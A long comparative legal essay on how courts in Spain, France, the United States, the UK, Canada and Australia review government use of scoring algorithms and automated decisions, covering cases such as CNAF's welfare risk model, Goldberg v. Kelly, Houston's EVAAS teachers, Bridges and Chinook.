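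The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) treats access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the administration, and more than a guideline for good government. The transparency law allows limits on access, including for intellectual property and public security, but any limit must be justified and proportionate. Where a limit covers only part of the information, the authority should normally release the rest. The court weighed the competing interests and ordered the government to provide the code. An agency could still win another case if it identified a concrete security risk.

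A dispute in France concerns a system that predicts errors instead of applying eligibility rules. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), which runs the family branch of the French welfare system, uses software to score households by risk. Every month the software analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million risk scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association that has led the campaign against the system. An official decides whether to check a high-scoring household.

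La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the algorithm's source code, which French law treats as an administrative document. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, the association's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, says CNAF refused, arguing that publication would compromise the fight against fraud. In December 2022 the French commission on access to administrative documents advised that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release older ones. CNAF handed over two old versions in 2023 but blacked out some criteria it still used. La Quadrature du Net ran invented households through the code and found that scores rose with each sign of hardship.

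Fifteen organisations sued before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined in January 2026. They rely on data protection law and the ban on discrimination, and want the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice. The French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, gave the court an opinion that La Quadrature du Net describes as confirming serious discrimination. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports more cautious wording from the opinion, that a "presumption of indirect discrimination seems established".

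On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new model, including the weights. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended the secrecy of its current code, as La Quadrature du Net pointed out to the judges. The lawsuit had originally challenged a different model, from 2018, which CNAF had used until the turn of the year. La Quadrature du Net (2026) formally requested that model on 28 January. Releasing the latest version does not help someone whom an earlier version selected for a check. The Conseil d'État told the parties that the written stage would close at the end of January 2026, and the organisations expected a public hearing that spring.

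### Which errors each degree of disclosure can reveal

Authorities can disclose their use of software, an explanation of the individual case, the criteria, or the code. Suppose a discount goes to families who earn up to €15,000 plus €3,000 per child, but a programming mistake makes the software count only the first two children. A family with three children and an income of €23,000 is entitled to the discount, because its limit is €24,000. The program applies a limit of €21,000 and denies the discount.

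If the agency tells the parents only that software made the decision, they learn only that they might want to ask questions. Publishing the criteria would not help much, because the written criteria are correct. If the agency explains that the family would have qualified with an income of €21,000, the parents can compare this with the published rule and find the mistake. A programmer reading the code could also find it, and would see that it affects every family with three or more children.

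Suppose the program is correct but a register wrongly records the family's income as €26,000. The code and criteria would not reveal this error, but the parents would spot it at once if they saw the figure. So an agency that publishes everything about its software may still leave claimants unable to correct their own cases.

| Error | Notice | Explanation of the case | Criteria | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
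| Wrong fact about the person | No | Yes | No | No |
| Program departs from the law | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Openly discriminatory factor | No | If it mentions the factor | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral factor that disadvantages a group | No | Rarely | Sometimes | With data on the people affected |
| High rate of false positives | No | No | No | No |

A list of factors reveals much less than the rules for combining them. France Travail, the French employment agency, has tested a decision tree, trained on 60,000 past checks, that selects jobseekers for checks on whether they are looking for work. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail déploie un outil de profilage algorithmique* (2026) published the model's 26 variables, among them education, missed appointments and whether the person's CV is on the agency's website. La Quadrature had used CNAF's old code to simulate which groups CNAF's model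 would target, but it could not do the same for France Travail's model without the rules.

When a system has learned its rules from data, even its complete code does not show whether the data support those rules. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that CNAF did not release the data used to train its new model. Outsiders can see that receiving the minimum income benefit or a wage top-up for low earners still raises a household's score, but they cannot check whether the training data justify this. CNAF says this is because recipients report their income every three months, which creates more opportunities for error.

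Statistics on who gets checked can reveal a disparity even if nobody outside the agency has seen the code. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* gives CNAF's figures for 2024, which compare the households CNAF pays with those it checked because of data mining.

| Group | Share of recipients | Share of data-mining checks |
|---|---|---|
| Head of household unemployed | 10% | 22% |
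| Single-parent families | 16% | 49% |
| Minimum income recipients | 13% | 51% |

By these figures, a household on the minimum income was about seven times as likely as other households to face such a check. This does not prove that the model is unlawful, because these households might also make more errors. Judging that would require knowing how often checks on each group found a real overpayment, and how many overpayments checks would have found among households picked at random.

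### Testing the arguments for secrecy

Disclosing a factor creates a risk of gaming only if knowing it helps someone to cheat. A single mother can't stop being a single mother to lower her score, and a family on the minimum income would have to give up the benefit, so publishing these factors carries little risk. A jobseeker can post an online CV just to feign interest in work, but posting it is still something the agency wants. Factors that people can easily change without changing their behaviour deserve more protection, and so do exact thresholds.

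CNAF's new model targets overpayments likely to exceed €600 over six months, according to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles*. Someone who knows this could try to keep undeclared income low enough to stay under that threshold. That would limit the loss to the state, and other checks could still catch the cheat, since data mining accounted for less than 1% of the 31.5 million verifications in 2024. An organised group that files hundreds of false claims is a more serious threat, because it has the resources to study the model and adapt each claim to it.

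CNAF's decision to publish is the best evidence that its earlier fears were exaggerated, but it is not conclusive. A fair test would compare how much the checks recover before and after January 2026, allowing for the change of model.

Agencies can also choose some people for checks at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check by studying the criteria. Minutes of CNAF's ethics group (CNAF, 2025) record that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks, because the legal risk around targeting models is high. The group also considered officials' freedom to depart from the tool a central question. Random checks find fewer errors per hour of work, but they show how common errors are among people the model does not select.

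The French compromise of releasing only retired versions works if agencies replace their models often. CNAF built its 2018 model on data from 2015 to 2017 and kept it until 2026, so the first people it selected would have had to wait about eight years to see its rules.

Confidential disclosure to a judge, the solution in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, avoids both the gaming problem and the wait. It suits a fraud model better than publication does, but the claimant can't answer evidence she hasn't seen. She may be the only person in the courtroom who knows, for instance, that a suspicious gap in her employment was a hospital stay.

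### What a judge can do when only the agency understands the system

A judge who can't assess the software can still decide which side has to prove its case. In 1989 the Court of Justice did this in a case about the Danish company Danfoss, whose employees could not tell how their pay was set. Once a worker showed that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the company had to prove that it did not discriminate. A court could treat a welfare agency the same way if the statistics showed a large disparity and the agency would not explain its model. French law helps claimants because it also prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability, the ground on which the Défenseur des droits relied.

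Shifting the burden of proof can punish an agency whose software is accurate but badly documented, at some cost to taxpayers. This seems acceptable because the agency chose the system and can keep records far more easily than a claimant can reconstruct them. The judges in the SyRI case went further and counted secrecy against the state without any proof of a disparity. Neither approach helps much when a person is affected by an isolated error, such as a wrong date in a register, because it leaves no pattern in the statistics.

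A judge can appoint an expert, as the Viennese court did, to test the agency's account instead of presuming it wrong. This works only if the agency has kept the necessary records. It can also be expensive, as it was with Bavaria's Palantir software, whereas CK's dispute was over only €10 a month. The expense is easier to justify when one report can serve everyone the same program has refused.

If the expert has to see confidential material, the judge can limit who else sees it. The EU directive on trade secrets provides a model. Under it, a court may restrict access to documents and hearings, but at least one person from each side and their lawyers must keep access. If benefit cases followed this rule, a claimant could point out the hospital stay without the fraud criteria becoming public.

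A judge needs no technical knowledge to annul a decision for lack of reasons, only to read the letter and see that it doesn't show which condition the claimant failed. Hungary's Curia doesn't let authorities supply the missing reasons later in their defence, which gives them an incentive to include them in the original letter. But an annulment usually sends the case back to the agency, which can refuse again with better reasons while the claimant waits without the money.

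Where the statute allows only one correct answer, a judge with the power to do so can calculate the entitlement and order the agency to pay it. This is the fastest remedy for the family with three children and does not require anyone to inspect the program, but the next such family would still be refused.

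## The United States: due process and the right to a hearing

American judges have no general proportionality test for reviewing a fraud or benefits system as a whole. When someone loses a benefit or a job because of software, the usual constitutional question is whether that person had a fair chance to dispute the decision. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take away "life, liberty, or property" without due process of law. Property includes benefits that a statute promises to everyone who meets its conditions, and public jobs from which employees can be fired only for good cause.

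Due process protects people against losing something they already have. A person probably loses nothing when a model's flag only leads an investigator to open a file, so someone the model repeatedly selects for checks has little basis for a court challenge until a payment stops.

### Goldberg v. Kelly: why a second official was not enough

New York City adopted a form of human review after welfare recipients sued over sudden terminations. A caseworker who doubted that someone was still eligible had to discuss it with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the record, and could add a written statement. If the senior official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear in person before an independent hearing officer only after payments had stopped.

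The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that this was not enough. Someone on welfare has no other resources, so a mistaken termination may remove "the very means by which to live" during the appeal. The city therefore had to hold a hearing before it stopped the money, with:

- timely notice that gives detailed reasons;
- a chance to question opposing witnesses and to present evidence and arguments orally;
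- a lawyer, if the recipient wants to hire one;
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision;
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing;
- a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind them.

New York's senior official mostly read what the caseworker had written, but a recipient at a hearing can add facts missing from the file and challenge the person who supplied the wrong ones. If applied strictly, the rule about evidence would also stop an agency from relying on a risk score it never presented at the hearing.

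### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later the Court declined to extend this protection to disability insurance. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968, at first for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled. He disputed one point in writing but still lost his benefits. He could have had an oral hearing, but only after the payments ended.

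In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of further safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court decided all three factors against Eldridge. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so the Court expected most recipients to suffer less from losing benefits than people on welfare would. It also considered doctors' reports a reliable basis for deciding whether to stop benefits. Hearings for everyone would have been expensive, partly because the government would have had to keep paying ineligible people while they waited.

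The factors resemble the last step of proportionality review, where a court weighs burdens against benefits, but they correspond only loosely to the earlier steps.

| Proportionality review | Closest American question |
|---|---|
| Does the measure serve a legitimate aim? | Not part of *Mathews*; a separate "rational basis" test asks this |
| Is it suitable for that aim? | The rational basis test again, which a crude tool can pass |
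| Would a milder measure work as well? | Would a better procedure prevent mistakes? (second factor) |
| Is the burden excessive? | Do the private interest and the risk of error outweigh the government's interest? (all three factors) |

The third row matters most for automated systems. A European court can ask whether ordinary spot checks would make a fraud model unnecessary, while an American court applying *Mathews* takes the model as given and asks what the agency must do before acting on its output.

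To answer, the court needs to know the error rate. Suppose a hearing costs the state $400, hearings prevent four in five wrongful terminations, and each wrongful termination does $2,000 of harm to a family. Hearings are then worth their cost if more than 25% of proposed terminations are wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the average hearing prevents $80 of harm, and at 90% it prevents $1,440. The Court did not reduce due process to a formula like this, and it wrote that cost alone does not decide the matter. But the example shows that the value of a hearing depends heavily on the error rate, which an agency using an opaque system may never have measured.

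Even in Eldridge's case, which involved no software, the parties could not agree on the error rate. Critics of the procedure pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The Court preferred the reversal rate for all denials of benefits, which was 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding the mistakes that the agency had corrected at its first reconsideration. Both lower figures count a decision as correct if nobody appealed against it. They would therefore be low even for a system that made many mistakes, if the people it harmed did not understand its letters well enough to appeal.

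The Court also wrote that the procedure depends on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A judge who follows this may conclude from a low average error rate that nobody needs a hearing, even if one small group suffers most of the errors.

The procedure approved in *Mathews* was fairly transparent. Before the payments stopped, the agency told Eldridge its reasons, summarised the evidence and let him respond, and his representative could examine the whole file. The Court relied on each of these safeguards. Agencies that want to avoid hearings often cite *Mathews*, but it is weak support for denying a hearing to a claimant who is sent an unexplained result from a program, because that claimant has much less protection than Eldridge had.

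### Houston: a full hearing about a score nobody could check

Teachers in Houston had better hearings than Eldridge but still could not defend themselves. From 2011 the school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares the growth in their students' test results with the state average. Texas law entitled a teacher facing dismissal to a representative, cross-examination of witnesses and oral argument before the school board, but not to the formulas or data behind the scores. The local union and nine teachers sued in 2014.

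In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described how little the teachers or the district could verify about the teachers' scores. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district neither checked the scores itself nor hired anyone to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores.

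The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not correct them promptly. It explained that changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to reanalyse the whole district, which might alter every other teacher's score. A teacher would therefore have needed everyone's data to confirm her own result. Even a small mistake could change a teacher's category, because a score of −2.01 on the district's scale fell into the lowest category and a score of −1.99 did not.

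The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court had ruled in 1982 that questioning the laboratory's director was no substitute for a second test. By the same reasoning, general information about EVAAS did not give teachers a fair chance to show that their scores were wrong.

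The district replied that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe this, because the school board aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by their scores. Teachers also alleged that supervisors had to adjust their classroom ratings to match the scores. The district denied this, but if the teachers were right, even the supervisors' ratings, which looked like independent human judgement, partly repeated the software's output.

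SAS did not have to reveal anything. The judge wrote that where a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This stops the agency from dismissing people on the basis of a secret algorithm and avoids the argument over publication that occupied the Spanish and French courts.

The teachers lost their separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the rational basis test allows governments to use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". A court applying proportionality would have examined the scores' reliability more closely.

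The ruling allowed the due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017, Education Week (2017) reported. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in effect ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

### Idaho: reasons that did not explain the cut

Idaho used a formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When budgets fell, the state sent letters listing factors that might have contributed. The ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes federal judge Lynn Winmill's finding that a letter did not identify "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". A family therefore could not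 tell whether to dispute an assessment, a diagnosis or the arithmetic.

The state appealed against an order extending a ban on the cuts. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the appeals court ruled that Medicaid law requires an agency to give its reasons in the notice itself. In March 2016 Winmill struck down the formula too. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes the finding that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights".

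A settlement then gave participants some of what they would need at a hearing. It promised budget letters that better explain changes, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, and copies of the booklet in which an assessor scores each person's abilities. If an assessor wrongly recorded that a man can cook for himself, his sister could find the error in the booklet.

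Building a fair replacement for the formula proved harder. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a history of the case by the participants' lawyers, says the state still had not introduced one when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Wisconsin: a secret score with a warning attached

Houston's "one factor" argument had succeeded a year earlier in a criminal case, *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin court had seen Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, before it sent him to prison. The company would not disclose how it weighted the factors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court found no violation of due process because the score was a "non-determinative factor", as the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas later summarised the ruling.

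The Wisconsin judges also required any report that gives a sentencing judge a COMPAS score to warn that the tool's weights are secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it overrates the risk posed by minority offenders.

A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful because COMPAS may overstate the risk for some defendants, but she cannot tell from them whether it has done so for the defendant before her, or by how much. Experiments on discriminatory advice also give little reason to expect that a warning will stop people from following such advice.

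The two rulings differ partly because the evidence of how the scores were used differed. Houston's school board had set written targets for removing teachers with low scores. Loomis had no comparable proof of how much weight the judge gave COMPAS, and a judge can sincerely call a score a minor factor without knowing how much it influenced the sentence.

### Humanities grants: the official and the chatbot

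A ruling on 7 May 2026 concerned officials who did have records of how they had used a machine's output. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending, had sent two employees to review the agency's grants. They looked mainly for projects related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

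The agency's staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI. Federal judge McMahon (2026) recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants that staff had marked as unrelated. He asked it to answer in fewer than 120 characters whether each one related "at all to DEI". He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT flagged grants for a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" exhibition and for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes.

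The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called those answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. McMahon found that the cancellations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the Free Speech Center's account of the case.

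The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, was in theory the human reviewer. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons in the spreadsheet, but he could see that some of them made no sense, and he asked DOGE to spare those projects. The DOGE employees refused and sent the termination letters themselves, with his name typed at the bottom, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". McDonald lacked the power to correct even the errors he recognised, unlike a hearing officer in Houston, who could reject a score but had no means of checking it.

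This was not a due process ruling, so it does not establish that the scholars were entitled to a hearing. It also does not stop agencies from using language models. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, concludes from it that agencies should use these models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the output. The two employees could easily have checked a 120-character answer against the grant application, but they never opened the applications.

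The public might never have learned of ChatGPT's role without discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to search again, it produced about 3,700 more.

### Software that writes the record

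A court can demand missing documents only if somebody created them. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a program that affects what officials write down. Examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim at the Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It leads them through the five steps of the legal test with screens and required fields, then turns their answers into a standard explanation. That explanation becomes the agency's official account and part of the record that judges later read.

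eCAT does not decide claims, and a uniform explanation is probably easier to review than the notes of thousands of examiners. Talbert's concern is that a legally permissible line of reasoning will vanish if the screens do not provide for it. A judge who finds no trace of an argument cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected it or never had the option.

The evidence that this has happened in eCAT is weak. Talbert's main example is an update that stopped examiners from inadvertently using one rule to decide a claim, which may simply have prevented mistakes. A clearer case is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make about detained people. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

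American agencies must normally publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert would extend this requirement to major changes in software that officials have to use, if the software restricts lawful reasoning across many cases and shapes the record for the courts. The public would then learn of a change like the removal of the "release" option before it affected anyone, and the agency would not have to publish its code.

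The administrative law judge at a disability hearing decides the claim afresh, so the claimant can raise an argument that eCAT left out. A federal court that later reviews the decision must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so the hearing may be the claimant's last chance to add what is missing from the record.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot and the federal rules

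Since 1 January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, has used AI to screen certain treatments in six states. Under the pilot, called WISeR, private contractors review doctors' requests before treatment or before payment. Medicare has said that a licensed clinician, not the software, must make any final decision to refuse payment.

*The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, points out that the contractors' pay comes from the savings their denials produce. A contractor that gives its clinicians more time and encourages them to overrule the software will spend more on staff and may earn less, though this does not prove that clinicians approve wrongful denials. *Goldberg* required an impartial decision-maker, and a patient could reasonably doubt that a company with a share in the savings employs one. The strength of the incentive depends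 on what a contractor loses when a patient wins an appeal.

The main federal rules on such systems are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and, where appropriate, offer those affected a human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

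"Principal basis" is a broader test than the GDPR's "solely", so an agency cannot avoid the memorandum just by having someone sign each decision. Testing and monitoring could also produce the error rates that courts need for the second *Mathews* factor. But the memorandum directs only federal agencies. It would not have covered Houston's schools or Idaho's budgets, and a claimant cannot rely on it as she can on a statute.

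The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 set a more specific rule. Agencies may not cut off benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the information and let the person respond. This works better for a match that suggests undeclared wages, which an official can check with the employer, than for a risk score.

States can add their own protections, but these can be fragile. Colorado passed a law guaranteeing notice, an explanation and human review of automated decisions in certain sectors. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a company owned by Elon Musk in a lawsuit challenging the law. The Contrarian reports that Colorado gutted the law within weeks, before any court had ruled.

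### When the hearing comes too late

Hearings are better than internal review at correcting errors in the agency's records when the affected person knows the facts. For example, a man who lost his job can bring his termination letter.

Hearings are less suited to finding a fault in the system, because each one concerns one person. MiDAS, a program used by Michigan's unemployment agency, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of its flags were wrong, according to The Contrarian, and the state paid $20 million. At that rate, a hearing officer who examined 14 accusations would expect to throw out 13. Anyone who hears enough of these cases should notice the problem, but hearings don't help people who pay without appealing or miss the deadline to appeal.

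The EU's passenger-screening units also rejected most of their hits, but did so before contacting the police. In Michigan, people received the accusations years before the corrections.

Class actions can make up for some of this. In Idaho, one injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance without participants having to win thousands of separate hearings. But such a case requires lawyers willing to work on it for years and a judge who agrees that the members of the group have the same complaint.

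A hearing can also reach the right result too late. In Eldridge's time, disability claimants who lost their benefits waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. The majority thought that other public assistance would support them in the meantime. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were sleeping in one bed. In 2009 an automated system in Indiana cut off the benefits of Omega Young, a cancer patient who had missed a renewal appointment because she was in hospital. She died the day before she won her appeal.

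*Goldberg* addresses delay by requiring the state to keep paying benefits until the hearing, which helps only people who already receive them. In 2022, Robert Austin applied in Texas for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid for his daughter while the two were living in his car. They qualified, but the state's automated system turned them down, and nobody he called could tell him why. Because he was a new applicant, he had no benefits for the state to continue while he appealed.

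## The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Africa

Courts in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and South Africa review government decisions under rules that judges developed for human officials. Software now does part of those officials' work, and the four countries differ on when a human must decide, what that human must know, and what a court can make an agency explain.

### United Kingdom: police who had not tested their software

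South Wales Police used facial recognition on crowds in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. The software compared each passing face with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match. When it found a match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was near the cameras on both days, challenged the practice in court. The judges who first heard his claim dismissed it, partly because they considered the officer's check an important failsafe.

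In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that having a person check each facial recognition match was not enough. British public authorities must consider in advance how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes, and must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. The police had never established whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than with others, and checking matches one at a time does not show this. The court added that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, which is why judges warn juries in criminal trials about such evidence.

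The police offered figures showing that the software had produced 290 alerts over about a year, of which 208 were false. False alerts made up 66% of the alerts for men and 82% of those for women. A police officer testified that he had seen no bias. The judges replied that nobody could tell from these figures whether the software was biased, because the police did not know how many men and women had passed the cameras without an alert.

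There were 124 false alerts for men and 84 for women. If equal numbers of men and women walked past, the software wrongly flagged men about one and a half times as often as women. If three men passed for every woman, it wrongly flagged women about twice as often as men. The police could not tell which was closer to the truth because they had deleted the other faces to protect people's privacy.

A separate test with volunteers avoids this problem. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory ran one for the police on a later version of the software. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones.

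The manufacturer, NEC, had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable, but held that the police could not pass their duty on to a supplier. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test for discrimination. In this case the police had to make the enquiries. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020), Bridges won on this point even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

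Bridges also won because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. But he lost on proportionality because the judges weighed the system's potentially great benefits against its effect on him, which they considered minor, although the police had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces. The equality duty concerns the authority's process, so an authority that investigates properly can largely decide how much weight to give the results, as long as it obeys the separate ban on discrimination.

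### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of the GDPR's Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

Unlike EU law, the Act generally permits such decisions. It mainly restricts those that use sensitive data. For other significant decisions, the agency must inform the person, let her comment on the decision and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks.

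The Act does not specify what the human must know. According to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, a review will probably count as meaningful if the reviewer has discretion to change the result and does more than rubber-stamp it. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that declare whether certain arrangements are meaningful. They could use this power to require that reviewers see the evidence, or to approve very minimal reviews.

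Police may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The intelligence services have a lower standard. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision does not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

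### A secret model for selecting benefit claims

The safeguards in the Act apply to significant decisions, and an agency can argue that choosing whom to investigate is not one. In 2026 the DWP was testing a machine-learning model that helps select which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will always decide what happens to a selected claim, but that some of the selection criteria will stay secret.

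According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, only 21% of reviews find a payment error. Big Brother Watch writes that more than two million people are expected to undergo a review by the end of the decade. If the rate stays the same, about 1.6 million will have to produce documents for a review that finds no payment error. The Department for Work and Pensions responds that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion.

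The 21% figure describes the reviews in general, so it does not show how well the new model works. The DWP could find out by comparing the claims the model selects with claims selected at random. It also has reason to compare groups of claimants, because internal documents that Big Brother Watch obtained show disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness in an earlier model for advance payments and in several pilot tools. *Bridges* requires the DWP to make reasonable enquiries about bias but does not entitle claimants to see the results.

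British judicial review is poorly suited to disputes about software. *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), a speech by a UK Supreme Court judge, explains that courts do not usually order disclosure of documents or hear experts in these cases, and that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. Courts rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires an authority to explain fully all the facts relevant to the case.

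Even an honest authority cannot give such an explanation if it does not understand the software it bought. Lord Sales suggests that courts may then have to presume that the decision was unlawful and require a human official to decide again. British courts have not yet adopted this presumption, but it would give agencies a strong reason not to buy systems they cannot explain.

### Canada: a questionnaire that sets the level of review

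Canada's federal government has the most detailed rules of the four countries on when a human must decide. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Before a department uses such a system, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and its possible effects on people. The questionnaire score puts the system at one of four levels.

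| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| May software decide alone? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Preparation of staff | None required | Documentation | Documentation and a course | Documentation and repeated courses |
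| Explanation | General, for common results | For the person refused | For the person refused | For the person refused |

At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires staff to know more as the stakes rise, which the British Act does not. It addresses the problem the Welsh police had with NEC by requiring departments that buy software to keep the right to access it, test it and let outside experts audit it.

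The department scores its own system, however, and can lower the score. If it earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as testing the data for bias, the system's impact score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where the software may decide alone. This encourages departments to take precautions, but it also lets them use those precautions in place of a decision by an official.

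The directive is an internal federal policy, not a statute. It does not bind the provinces, and it exempts national security systems. Someone wrongly refused by a program will usually have to challenge the refusal itself rather than the department's answers to the questionnaire.

Canadian courts would then ask whether the refusal was reasonable. In *Vavilov* (2019), where an official had cancelled the citizenship of the Toronto-born son of Russian spies, the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges must examine the reasoning as well as the outcome. The reasons must form a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law, and they must reflect any severe consequences for the person affected. So an agency cannot defend a serious refusal by showing only that a good reason for it might have existed.

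#### The Chinook cases

Visa applicants have tried to use these principles to challenge Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canada's immigration department has used since 2018. Chinook displays data from many applications in rows so that an officer can process them faster, and it supplies standard wording for refusals. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions, which would put it outside the directive.

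In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that Chinook had produced the refusal. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that the court would assess from the record and the reasons whether the decision was reasonable, whatever tools the officer had used. The court upheld the refusal.

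This helps applicants, who can win by showing that the reasons ignore their evidence, without proving anything about the software. But it offers little protection when the reasons are coherent and nobody properly read the file. An officer can choose a plausible refusal from a menu in seconds. Officers copy their final notes into the main case system, and the department does not keep the working spreadsheet, so a judge who suspects that the officer only skimmed a row of data has little evidence to check.

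### Australia: when a computer's letter is not a decision

Australia has no general rule on when a human must decide, and Parliament settles the question in each statute. Social security law, for example, treats the output of an approved computer program as a decision by the head of the department.

Where no such provision applies, an automated output may not legally be a decision. In 2014 an Australian tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter to a Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest. The letter said that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest, arguing that nobody had decided to waive it.

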